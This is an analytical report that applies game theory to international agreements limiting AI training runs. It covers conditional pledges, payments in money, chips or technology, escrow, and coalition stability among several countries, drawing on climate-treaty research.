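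**A rollback vote** lets each player accept or reject the promises after everyone has made them. If anyone objects, all the promises are void and the players return to the original game. The second player would now reject anything below 3. An offer of 6 would leave the first player with 4 and the second with 3, and both would vote for it. With this vote, players can reach any division of the largest possible total that makes each of them better off than in an equilibrium of the original game.

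Geffner and colleagues consider the vote unrealistic in general, because it lets one party cancel another's binding contract. It seems more realistic for governments, because a treaty can state that none of its promises takes effect until every party has ratified it. If one parliament then votes no, no party is bound. The clause has to cover the leader's commitment to the limit as well as the money, or a failed ratification would leave the leader bound and unprotected.

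**Capped pledges in rounds.** In the other procedure, players cannot cancel their pledges and can add only a small amount in each round. The pledges are public, and another round begins only if everyone agrees. In the joint project, the first player could pledge 1 in each of six rounds. If either player departs from the plan, the other ends the process and both stay out of the project. The cap matters because a single small pledge can't change the game enough to remove that threat.

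The two governments in the running example could raise their mutual pledges by 1 per round. After seven rounds, breaking the limit alone would bring 59 and keeping it jointly would bring 60. Throughout, a race would remain an equilibrium worth 50 to each, so a government that cheated would expect to fall back to 50. Geffner and colleagues compare the procedure to disarmament, in which states reduce their arsenals gradually so that neither side is suddenly exposed.

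Geffner and colleagues prove that for almost any starting equilibrium there is a cap small enough for this to work. As with the vote, the players can reach any division of the maximum total that gives everyone more than they started with. But the theorem shows only that a good outcome is possible. The players may still disagree about how to divide the surplus, so Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as equal shares.

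A smaller cap also means more rounds. Rounds take no time in the model, but governments might need months for each one, and developers would keep training in the meantime. If AGI could arrive within a few years, a treaty that takes seven rounds to become effective may come too late. Governments could shorten the process by taking larger steps, as long as each step stays well below 16, the size at which a pledge changes what a country does when its rival races.

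### When a state overstates its costs

All these calculations require the payer to know what the recipient would give up. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) show that the ideal payment to a firm that reduces its output to spare a neighbour equals the profit it forgoes. But only the firm knows that profit, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. They cite a study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. The study attributed the failure of bargaining there to transaction costs, information that only one side had, and parties that didn't simply maximise their gains.

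*Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) states that a victim with full information can calculate the smallest payment that will stop a polluter. The victim cannot do this when payoffs are private. The paper cites Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), who showed that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every mutually beneficial trade takes place.

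In the running example, the private fact is how dangerous the follower thinks a race would be. A follower that puts c at 10 needs 6 to keep the limit alongside a committed leader. A follower that puts c at 20 would keep it without payment, but can collect 6 by claiming to be less worried than it is. Suppose the leader also puts c at 10. If it pays 6, it gets 54 with either follower. If it pays nothing, it gets 60 with the more worried follower and 34 with the other. Offering nothing is therefore better if the leader is more than 77% sure that it faces the more worried follower. A leader that is 80% sure will offer nothing and accept a 20% chance that the follower breaks the limit, although paying 6 would have prevented this. A leader that is less than 77% sure does better to pay, but may be paying for restraint it could have had for free.

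A government that hopes for a payment would lose money by admitting the evidence had persuaded it, which makes joint testing and shared incident reports less useful for bringing governments' estimates together. Governments would therefore do better to settle what they can about the evidence before anyone mentions compensation.

A payer that makes many offers can learn the right price by trial and error. In Scheid and colleagues' model, neither firm knows its own profits or the other's at first, but over enough rounds the average loss from bad offers shrinks towards zero. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) also describes a way for players to learn suitable payments without knowing one another's payoffs. Neither approach fits a training-run limit well, because governments may negotiate only a few such agreements. Scheid and colleagues also assume that the recipient learns to take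 whatever currently pays best, but a government might turn down a good offer this year to get a better one next year.

Calculating the best offer also becomes harder when the follower has private information. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can efficiently find a leader's best offer to one follower if the follower's payoffs are known. With private information, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of possibilities grows. A negotiator weighing two or three guesses about a rival has little trouble with the calculation, but will find it harder to decide how likely each guess is.

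Equal pledges and deposits reduce the reward for bluffing. If a treaty requires both countries to pledge the same amount, exaggeration brings no net payment, because the pledges cancel. Deposits make exaggeration costly, because a country that claims a strong temptation to cheat implies that it needs a large deposit to keep it honest, and the other side can ask for one. At a detection chance of 0.8 and a false-alarm chance of 0.05, claiming a temptation of 12 instead of 6 would raise the deposit from 8 to 16.

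Neither device helps with the country that is ahead and needs compensation to sign. It loses 5 by signing, but it can claim to lose 15 and its rival will still gain from paying. If it claims more than 25, the talks collapse, even though a deal would have benefited both countries.

The payer can check part of such a claim against outside evidence, such as what the country's developers have spent on chips and data centres or what they earn from their largest models. Much of the rest is a judgement about the value of reaching AGI first, which even an honest government would struggle to estimate. A payer should expect to pay somewhat more than the true cost, and should set its maximum before it hears the other side's claim.

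## Choosing between money, technology and chips as payment

A payment worth 6 in the running example could be cash, the use of a finished AI model, technical knowledge or chips. The form of payment affects whether either side keeps the bargain. A country that receives a lump sum can go back to training large models, but if the money comes in yearly payments, the payer can stop once its rival has fallen too far behind to catch up. Paying in technology avoids both problems under some conditions, but it also makes the recipient more capable.

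### Sharing older knowledge with the laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states competing to develop transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic balance between them. The paper is a preliminary draft and covers research in general rather than training compute.

In the model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, measured in whole units, and one state starts ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a new unit of knowledge. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Neither state knows how much knowledge transformative AI requires. Each discovery that is new to both states has a fixed chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period and the other state loses.

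Knowledge is also useful before the race ends. A state gets the whole benefit of knowledge that only it has, and the two states split the benefit of knowledge they share. At the end of each period, the leader can give the laggard knowledge it has already tested, which the laggard can use without risking the same accidents.

In the deal Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps its last discovery, transformative AI, to itself. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

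For compute rules, this would mean a training-run limit that binds only the laggard, while the leader keeps training. It resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The result doesn't automatically extend to a limit that binds both countries.

### Why money can fail where technology works

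A single large payment fails because the laggard can resume its research once it has the money, and there is no authority above the two states to make it pay it back.

Paying in instalments lets the leader stop if the laggard cheats, but it can also prevent any deal. The gap grows during a deal because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard pauses its research. Suppose the laggard would give up racing without payment once it was five units behind. From then on, the leader could stop paying without causing a race. At a gap of four, the laggard knows that the next discovery will end its payments, so it resumes research while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at a gap of four. The same reasoning applies at three, and so on back to the start, so the two never make a deal.

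When the payment is technology, the gap between the leader and the laggard stays constant. The laggard can resume the race as easily in the tenth year as in the first, and this threat gives the leader a lasting reason to honor the deal.

The choice between technology and money depends partly on how quickly discoveries arrive. If the leader has a 5% chance of a discovery in each period, a laggard at a gap of four can expect 20 more periods of payments and may be content to wait. If the chance is 80%, it can expect little more than one. Stafford and Trager find that technology works and money doesn't when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. For other values both work, and for some only money does, so the paper gives no general reason to prefer technology.

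### How far behind the laggard can be

In the paper's worked example, a technology deal holds only if the gap is two units. The laggard defects if the gap is one, and the leader defects if it is three or more.

In this case, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A unit of knowledge yields 0.9 per period. Each state that does research causes accidents that lower both states' payoffs by 0.25 per period on average. Winning is worth 1 in every later period, and losing lowers a state's payoff by 4. Payoffs lose 5% of their value for each period of delay, so receiving 1 in every later period is worth 19 today.

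The next table shows what causes the result. Its figures are calculated from the model's payoffs and leave out the value of the knowledge each state already has.

| Gap | Leader saves by withholding one unit | Leader loses from the race that follows | Laggard's payoff in the deal | Laggard's payoff in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8.6 | 11.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| **2** | 8.6 | 9.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
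| **3** | 8.6 | 8.1 | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| **4** | 8.6 | 7.3 | −2.4 | −10.2 |

By refusing to share a unit, the leader avoids giving up half of its benefit, or 0.45 per period, worth about 8.6 today. The leader loses more than that in the race that follows only if the laggard is close enough to have a fair chance of winning. The laggard would win about 35% of races that start at a gap of one, 24% at two and 17% at three. The chance at a gap of one is too good for the laggard to give up.

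Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on high stakes. If the harm from losing the race is 1 instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear that it always defects. Money works better in that case. If the leader paid 3 at the end of every period in which the laggard had done no research, both would keep the deal at any gap. The payments continue because the laggard would never stop racing on its own. Even far behind, it gains an average of 3.4 per period from research and loses 1.25, including the harm its own accidents do to it.

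The leader's willingness to keep sharing technology also depends on how much harm accidents do. If a second state's research reduced the leader's payoff by at least 0.45 per period instead of 0.25, the leader would keep sharing no matter how far ahead it was, just to keep the laggard from experimenting. Technology is therefore a more promising payment when the main danger comes from many developers making their own mistakes.

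### When one side can't see what the other is doing

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two ways.

In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret. Using its discoveries openly would expose it, and so would an accident. Cheating is appealing because the laggard still receives the leader's older knowledge if its own research fails. This prevents a deal for some parameter values, but for others the laggard complies even though nobody can check, especially if transformative AI is far off or accidents are frequent or harmful. Complying can be better for the laggard even when secret research carries no risk of exposure, because research costs money and the shared knowledge is free.

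In the other extension, the laggard can't tell when the leader has discovered something, so the leader shares one unit at fixed intervals instead. This works for some values too, but a leader that makes no discoveries for long enough runs out of units to share. The laggard can't distinguish that from cheating, so the deal collapses even though both sides were honest.

Each extension removes monitoring on only one side, so they don't show that a deal could survive if neither state could monitor the other. Stafford and Trager also argue that large-scale cheating would probably show up in hiring and purchases. That seems reasonable for training runs, since a large run needs many chips. But a state that had received those chips as payment would be harder to monitor.

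### When the laggard has to pay the leader

A country that is ahead may want compensation before it signs a joint limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers this case. The paper is about a proposed security processor on AI chips that could prove to other countries how the chips had been used, or block forbidden uses.

The paper gives a value of 1 to an agreement that preserves the current balance of power. Winning the race is worth v, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that a country wins if it breaks the agreement first, the country keeps the agreement when

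v × (1 − d) × w < 1

With v at 1.5 and d at 10%, w has to be below 0.74, which gives the three-to-one odds mentioned earlier. The result is sensitive to v. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the chance of catastrophe has to be about a third to keep the same limit on w. The paper also gives d > 1/v as the condition for the agreement to be stable whatever w is, but its own inequality gives d > 1 − 1/v. With v at 1.5, the agreement is therefore stable at any w if the chance of catastrophe is above one third.

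The same test applies to joining, with w now meaning a country's chance of winning if nobody signs. The paper suggests that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values for the other variables. But with the values from the paper's example, the leader gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and should refuse. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. At 20%, racing is worth 0.96.

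The paper suggests that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader that refuses an agreement. In the example, the concessions would have to be worth a little over 0.08 to the leader. The laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, so an equal agreement would leave it 0.73 better off. It would keep most of that gain after making the concessions, if it loses about as much from each one as the leader gains.

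That range is probably too wide. The paper's model treats defeat by a rival and destruction as equally bad, although the paper acknowledges that states would prefer defeat. If losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.3, the leader gets about 1.13 from racing and the laggard about 0.49, so the concession has to be between 0.13 and 0.51. A deal is still possible, but the leader needs a larger concession and the laggard would offer less.

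A laggard has little AI technology that a leader would want, so it would have to pay in money or trade terms, or let the leader keep a larger share of the permitted compute. Granting a larger share avoids a transfer of money, but it would give the leader a better starting position if the agreement failed.

### Comparing four forms of payment

Four practical questions help in choosing a form of payment. The answers in the table are judgements and assume that the recipient is a rival.

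| | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it speed up the recipient's AI work? | Can the parties measure its value? | Will legislatures approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Future instalments only | Indirectly, because it can buy chips and researchers | Exactly | Difficult, since taxpayers see the cost |
| **Model access** | At once | Somewhat, because models help with AI research | Fairly well if companies already sell access | Probably the easiest |
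| **Technology** | Future knowledge only | Directly | Poorly | Difficult |
| **Chips** | Future deliveries, and delivered chips only if they have a working lock | Directly | Well | Difficult for a rival, easier for a partner |

A payment that the leader can cut off at any moment protects the leader if the laggard cheats, but leaves the laggard exposed if the leader cheats. Model access is the clearest example. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let a laggard use its technology through an API, an online connection that doesn't reveal how the system works. The leader could shut this off within minutes, and the laggard would have learned much less than it would from having the technology. If the leader keeps advancing, a deal that pays in model access may therefore unravel in the same way as one that pays in money.

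This is less of a problem under a limit that binds both countries. If neither can train larger models, the leader doesn't extend its lead while it pays, and the laggard can still retaliate. Money and model access therefore suit a joint limit better than a limit on the laggard alone.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster a follower paid in chips could catch up during a joint pause. In its illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. The leader then has less time to respond to a secret advance, and deterring one takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

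In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the time the follower needs to catch up falls below 6.89 months. If nothing else changed, paying the follower enough chips to match the leader would make the agreement unsustainable from its first day. Smaller chip payments would do less harm, but each would shorten the time the leader has to respond.

Technology has a similar drawback. In the same scenario, the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Cutting this flow lengthens the catch-up time, so deliberate sharing would presumably shorten it. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A payment that closes the gap could therefore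 cause the deployment it was meant to prevent.

Stafford and Trager's deal relies on the laggard's ability to race, because a leader that is still training keeps sharing technology only if it faces a credible threat. In Gan's scenario, that ability can undermine a joint pause, because a leader that has stopped training needs time to react if the laggard starts again. Under a joint limit, it is therefore better to share safety knowledge, such as ways to test models or operate them securely. Gan finds that verified safety research by both countries extends the period in which cooperation can last from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

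**Measurement.** A treaty can specify an exact sum of money or number of chips, but it can hardly specify an amount of technical knowledge, because the recipient can't judge the knowledge until it has received it, and by then the leader can't take it back. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or disclose listed milestones on a schedule. The parties would still dispute whether the leader had held something back.

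Legislators who vote to pay a rival country have to defend a visible expense. Offering access to AI models may need no public money, though a government would have to compensate companies for selling below the market price. Governments can also reward another country by letting it buy something they would otherwise withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that American chip controls have enough bipartisan support to last for the foreseeable future. The controls make permission to buy chips valuable, but the support for them would make it hard to grant that permission to a rival.

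### Chip sales with conditions

In November 2025, the United States approved chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the department's export-control bureau will monitor compliance.

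This is a large amount of compute. If each chip sustained 10^15 FLOP per second during training, 35,000 of them would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Yet the approvals cost the American government little, because the companies pay for the chips, and an executive department rather than Congress announced them.

The approvals show that a government can attach reporting duties to chips and find willing buyers. They are much weaker evidence that offering chips could secure a limit on training runs. The announced conditions apply to two companies and concern security and reporting, which burden a buyer far less than a limit on training runs would. Neither country competes with the United States at the frontier of AI.

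The American government also wanted these sales, which the Commerce Department said would promote American dominance in AI. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) argued that the United States needs such partnerships to build more computing capacity than China. A seller that wants a sale this much can't threaten very convincingly to stop it. The brief also discusses making the requirements public, which would let other governments see what the buyers had agreed to in return for the chips.

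Before the approvals, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* had warned that large importers such as these two countries might resent limits on their access to chips. It also predicted that controls would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less compute. A country will give up less for permission to buy chips as it gains more of these alternatives.

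Even without a lock, chips already delivered as payment lose some of their value over time. If the world's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for a single frontier lab, a fixed stock of chips falls to a sixteenth of its original share in two years. The recipient then needs new deliveries to keep its position, and the payer can make these depend on compliance. But a well-supplied follower could catch up in 4.4 months, long before its share fell that far.

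### Escrow and deposits

In an escrow arrangement, the payer gives the money to a third party, which releases it when the recipient has met agreed conditions. This addresses both problems with money, because the laggard can't take the whole sum and resume its research, and the leader can't stop paying once it is safely ahead.

The deposit deters the follower from breaking the limit only while the amount left in the account exceeds what the follower would gain. In the running example with c at 10, that gain is 6. Suppose the leader deposits 12 and the third party releases 2 at the end of each of six years. After four years without a breach, only 4 remains, so the follower would gain more than it lost by breaking the limit. If the third party instead releases 1 a year for five years and 7 at the end of the sixth, the follower always has at least 7 to lose. This ignores interest and assumes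 that inspectors catch every breach. With weaker inspection, the last payment has to be larger.

A deposit from the recipient, described earlier as a remedy for weak inspection, works best for a country that has money but is not trusted by its rival. A poor laggard may be unable to raise a deposit and would have to accept back-loaded payments instead.

Technology is harder to place in escrow. A third party could hold designs or model files and release them on a schedule, after checking that they were what the leader had promised. But the leader can't deposit discoveries it hasn't made yet, so over a long agreement the laggard would still have to trust the leader to deposit new ones.

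Chips offer more ways to withdraw the payment. A neutral country could host them in its own data centres, let the recipient use them remotely, and end access if inspectors found a breach. Alternatively, built-in security processors could stop the chips from running without a current digital licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that this would also help with chips a country claims to have lost, since nobody would renew their licences.

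A recipient would have good reason to refuse chips that its rival could switch off at will. The paper proposes letting any one of several major states issue a valid licence, so that a chip would stop working only if they all agreed. This protects the recipient, but it also means that a single friendly state could keep the chips running if the recipient broke the agreement. The paper also warns that existing commercial security designs probably have important weaknesses. For now, a payer should assume that it can't reliably disable chips it has delivered.

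A leader may also have to guarantee how it will treat the laggard after winning, which no payment covers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It distinguishes costly signals, which reveal the leader's intentions or change its incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make it difficult or impossible for the leader to abuse its position. A deposit changes the leader's incentives but still leaves it able to abuse its position, and a state that had just developed transformative AI might not care about losing the money.

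In Stafford and Trager's example, if a believable promise of this kind cut the laggard's loss from 4 to 1 per period while the leader's loss from defeat stayed at 4, the technology deal would hold at a gap of one as well as two. At a gap of three or more, the leader would still defect because the promise would not make it fear the laggard.

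## Bringing more than two jurisdictions into an agreement

An agreement between two countries to limit training runs ends if one of them leaves, but if one of five leaves, the other four may carry on. The country that left still benefits from the lower risk, and it may also attract the training runs that the others forbid. A promise or payment that works between two countries can therefore fail among five.

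Most of the research on this problem concerns pollution treaties, and many of its results assume identical countries.

### An agreement that unravels

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a game simple enough to solve by hand. In one example, each of five countries can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by 4 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. For compute rules, cooperating would mean keeping to a limit on training runs, and the benefit would be lower risk. The game omits the prize for reaching AGI first, which would make leaving an agreement even more tempting.

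| Countries keeping the limit | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 |
| **3** | 5 | 9 |
| **4** | 8 | 12 |
| **5** | 11 | – |

A coalition here is the group of countries that have signed the agreement. It is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these two tests to a 1983 study of cartels.

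The coalition of all five fails the first test, because a country that leaves gets 12 instead of 11. With four members, a country that leaves gets 9 instead of 8, and with three it gets 6 instead of 5. A coalition of two passes. If one member left, the other would lose 4 and gain only 3 from its own limit, so it would drop the limit too and both would get 0 instead of 2. The pair is also externally stable, since a third country would get 5 by joining and gets 6 outside. The five countries get 22 in total, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

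In Barrett's model, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to each country. If the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1, a coalition of 150 countries can hold, but each gains only 1. Large coalitions are therefore stable only when they achieve little. Barrett had already reached a pessimistic conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), using two different models of agreements that no outside authority can enforce.

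These results don't apply to reporting rules that governments would adopt on their own because they find the filings useful.

The relocation of training runs can help hold a complete agreement together, because a country that leaves also bears the risk of the runs it takes in. In the example, suppose that whenever at least one country is outside the agreement, runs that move there bring back a third of the risk each member removes. Each limit is then worth 3 to every country if all five have signed, but only 2 otherwise. A country that leaves the full agreement gets 8 from the other four limits, plus whatever it earns from the runs it attracts. If those earnings are below 3, it does better to stay. If they are above 3, it leaves, and the coalition shrinks to three members with 2 each. But relocation also makes partial agreements less valuable, and a government that doesn't believe in the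 danger will count only the earnings.

### Why retaliation gets harder with more members

Two countries can sometimes sustain a limit by threatening to race if either breaks it. Barrett asks whether countries would want to carry out such a threat. In the strategy he studies, a country that broke the limit must keep to it for a while as the others break it, and then everyone cooperates again. Each of the other countries gets a payoff of 3 while punishing.

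With only two countries, forgiving a breach at once would give the punisher 2, so it prefers to punish. With three countries, forgiving would give each of them 5, and with five it would give each 11, so they would all rather renegotiate than punish. A country that expects to be forgiven has no reason to comply, so in this example repetition can sustain full cooperation between two countries but not among three.

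Barrett also distinguishes between staying out of a treaty and breaking it after signing. At worst, a cheating member acts as it would if it had left the treaty, so a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter cheating. This assumes that everyone sees the breach, which is a large assumption for training runs.

### Paying outsiders to join

Now suppose that two of the five countries bind themselves to the limit and offer to pay the others to join. Leaving the full agreement would raise a country's payoff from 11 to 12, so each of the three recruits needs a payment of just over 1. The founders pay about 1.5 each, entirely from the surplus that the larger agreement creates, and end up with about 9.5, compared with the 2 they would get alone.

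Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, show that such self-financed transfers can increase the number of signatories, sometimes until every country cooperates, but only with some form of commitment. The example shows why. A recruit gets 12 and a founder gets 9.5. If one founder withdrew, the remaining founder would still gain by paying all four of its neighbours, and would end up with 7. So each founder would rather withdraw and be paid by the other as a recruit.

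Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that the larger coalition follows almost trivially once some countries are assumed to cooperate regardless of their interests, and that such a commitment doesn't fit the idea of a self-enforcing agreement. This is a fair criticism of the theory. In practice, it means a negotiator should find out whether the founders are bound before counting on their money. The founders could agree that the whole scheme ends if either of them leaves, but the one that remained would want to carry on and collect its 7, so the termination would have to be automatic.

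The prospect of payment also affects who becomes a founder. In *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, Hoel and Schneider (1997) assume that a country that stays out of a treaty loses something unrelated to the environment, such as standing or trade, and that this loss grows with the number of members. They compare agreements in which members pay outsiders to cut emissions with agreements in which they don't.

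| Countries in total | Members without payments to outsiders | Members with payments to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | 8 | 8 |
| **10** | 9 | 6 |
| **20** | 14 | 3 |
| **100** | 54 | 3 |

When members pay outsiders to cut emissions, a country that joins also takes on a share of those payments, so fewer join. A smaller group also makes smaller cuts, because members choose the cut that is best for their group. A group of three counts the damage to only three countries instead of 14. It also pays outsiders to cut only slightly more than its own members do. In one case with 20 countries, total emissions are 19.4 with no agreement, 13.9 with an agreement that rules out payments, and 17.7 with one that allows them.

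Hoel and Schneider urge caution in drawing policy conclusions from this example, and its large coalitions depend on how much a country is assumed to lose by staying out. But the incentive to wait seems general, because a government that hears late joiners will be paid for their restraint has a reason to delay. Founders could announce a deadline after which they will pay nobody. In the five-country example, though, a founder gains 3 from each additional country's limit, and the recruit will accept little more than 1, so the founders would be tempted to ignore the deadline. They would be better off paying everyone who signs by a certain date, including those who would sign without payment, if they can afford it.

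### When the outsiders are not worried

Side payments work better when some countries care much more about the danger than others. Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) found that they can be effective when countries differ strongly in this way, but do little among similar countries without prior commitment.

A change to the example shows how this can happen. Two countries still gain 3 from every limit in force, but the other three gain nothing and will keep a limit only for a payment of at least 4. The two worried countries together gain 6 from each extra limit, so they can afford the payment. If they recruit all three for 4 each, each worried country ends up with 5 instead of 2.

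Neither worried country wants to leave, so the agreement holds without any prior commitment. If one left, the other would gain only 3 from each recruit's limit, so it would stop paying 4 for each. At best, the country that left would receive just over 1 from the other for keeping its own limit, and would end up with about 3 instead of 5.

However, both worried countries will stay and pay only if the unworried countries' price is between 3 and 6. If the unworried countries accepted less, one worried country could pay them alone, and the other would leave. If they asked for more, the two couldn't pay even together. The asymmetry therefore has to be strong enough that the payers need each other, but not so strong that they can't meet the price.

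Governments do seem to differ about AI by this much. But in the example, every country's limit is equally valuable. In practice, an unworried government may have most of the frontier developers and ask for a very large sum to accept a limit. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), as reported by Grabisch and colleagues, found that large stable coalitions of dissimilar countries form only if they include countries that contribute little to reducing the problem. A long list of signatories can therefore be misleading if few of them could train a frontier model.

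### What later models change

Grabisch and colleagues' October 2026 paper reviews three decades of attempts to get past the early results, which predicted small coalitions. The coalitions are small partly because each country in the basic models assumes that the others will stay in if it leaves. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) instead let countries anticipate that others may leave too.

In the original five-country example, a member of a coalition of four gets 8. It would get 9 by leaving if the other three stayed, but a coalition of three isn't stable, so a second country would leave too and the first would end up with 6. The coalition of four therefore holds if its members think ahead. The coalition of five still doesn't hold, because a country that leaves it can rely on the other four to stay together.

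Another branch of this literature assumes that any departure destroys the whole agreement. A country that leaves the five then gets 0 instead of 11, so full cooperation is stable. The predicted size of the coalition thus depends heavily on what countries expect to happen after one of them leaves, and a treaty can influence those expectations.

Grabisch and colleagues' own model adds a cost of leaving and finds that it can make larger coalitions stable. In the example, an exit fee of just over 1 would keep all five countries in. The fee would not attract a country that had never signed, because that country would still get 6 outside a coalition of two, compared with 5 inside. It could even deter that country, since governments consider the cost of leaving before they join.

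Countries can also build an agreement in stages, with small blocs merging into larger ones. *Does the grand coalition form* (Heitzig, 2026) models this process and proves that an agreement covering everyone lasts once it has formed. Such an agreement is sure to form if there are only three players, if the players care little enough about the future, or if each of them prefers every global agreement to every smaller one. Otherwise, the players might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever.

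Heitzig gives the example of a country that sells carbon permits and earns more in a market that excludes a competitor. A country that exports chips might have a similar reason to prefer a small bloc. His model also assumes that members can make side payments of any size, and much of the case for expecting a global agreement depends on this assumption. A legislature that refuses to pay a rival would therefore be a serious obstacle.

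### Excluding countries instead of paying them

A coalition can also penalize countries that stay out. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. He finds that without penalties, the only stable coalitions are those that cut emissions very little. His calculations suggest that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries as long as the agreed carbon price is no higher than about $50.

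Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it restricts trade, which is separate from the problem the treaty addresses. In Barrett's game, members that retaliate against an outsider by abandoning their own limits also endanger themselves. A tariff lets them punish the outsider and keep the limits, although it still hurts their own consumers and exporters who depend on that trade.

The penalty is also weak while the club is small. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared problem produces, at best, a coordination game. In the five-country example, suppose each member can impose a cost of 0.3 on an outsider. Two members can impose only 0.6, so a third country gets 5.4 by staying out and 5 by joining. Four members can impose 1.2, so the fifth country gets 10.8 by staying out and 11 by joining.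 Coalitions of two and five are both stable, and the game has no mechanism for moving the countries from one to the other.

Payments could persuade the remaining countries to join. The third country needs 0.4 and the fourth needs 0.1. The fifth then joins without payment, and once all five are in, no country gains by leaving. The founders would have to be bound to the agreement until the fifth country signed, because until then they too would do better outside it. Combining payments with binding commitments therefore costs much less than relying on payments alone, and the payments can be temporary.

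*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or AI projects, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

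Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might have to apply both kinds of restriction to qualify for certification. In any scheme of penalties, each member would prefer to keep its own trade and leave the punishing to others. The certification rule addresses this problem because a state that went on selling chips to an outsider could lose access to the other members' markets.

Nordhaus's tariff covers all imports, so customs officers need to know only which country a product came from. The certification scheme's ban covers AI products and inputs, which ties the penalty more closely to the danger but requires someone to decide whether a product contains AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. As AI spreads through ordinary business, the ban might cover a large share of a country's exports and start to resemble a general embargo. Members might then hesitate to enforce it against a major trading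 partner.

The optimistic results for carbon don't show how well either scheme would support a limit on training runs. A modest tariff works in Nordhaus's calculations because the carbon price it supports is also modest. Reporting and oversight standards are probably undemanding enough for a trade penalty to secure. But a government that believes the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others would accept a great deal of lost trade before giving up its largest training runs.

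### Making entry depend on numbers

A minimum-participation clause extends the conditional promise to many parties by making a treaty binding only once a given number of countries have ratified it. Early ratifiers take on no burden until then, so they don't risk setting an example that a rival ignores.

If the clause in the five-country example requires all five to join, a country gets 11 by signing and 0 by refusing, so everyone should sign. But once four have ratified, they could drop the clause and go ahead without the fifth. The four would then get 8 each, and the fifth would get 12. If the fifth expects them to do this, it will refuse to sign.

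The clause is fully credible only if the signatories would prefer no agreement to a smaller one. In the example, this is true only for a minimum of two, the size of the coalition that is stable even without the clause. Barrett interprets the stable number as the minimum that a treaty would set. He also notes that most treaties have more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate rather than stop them from staying out.

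Coordination may be what a club needs, because with the trade penalties above, each of the five countries wants to join if the others do but doesn't want to go first. A clause that delays the limits and the penalties until all five have ratified spares the founders the losses they would bear while the club is too small, and it could replace the temporary payments. Four of them might still be tempted to go ahead without the fifth, but the fifth would then gain nothing by holding out, because four members can impose a large enough penalty to make it join.

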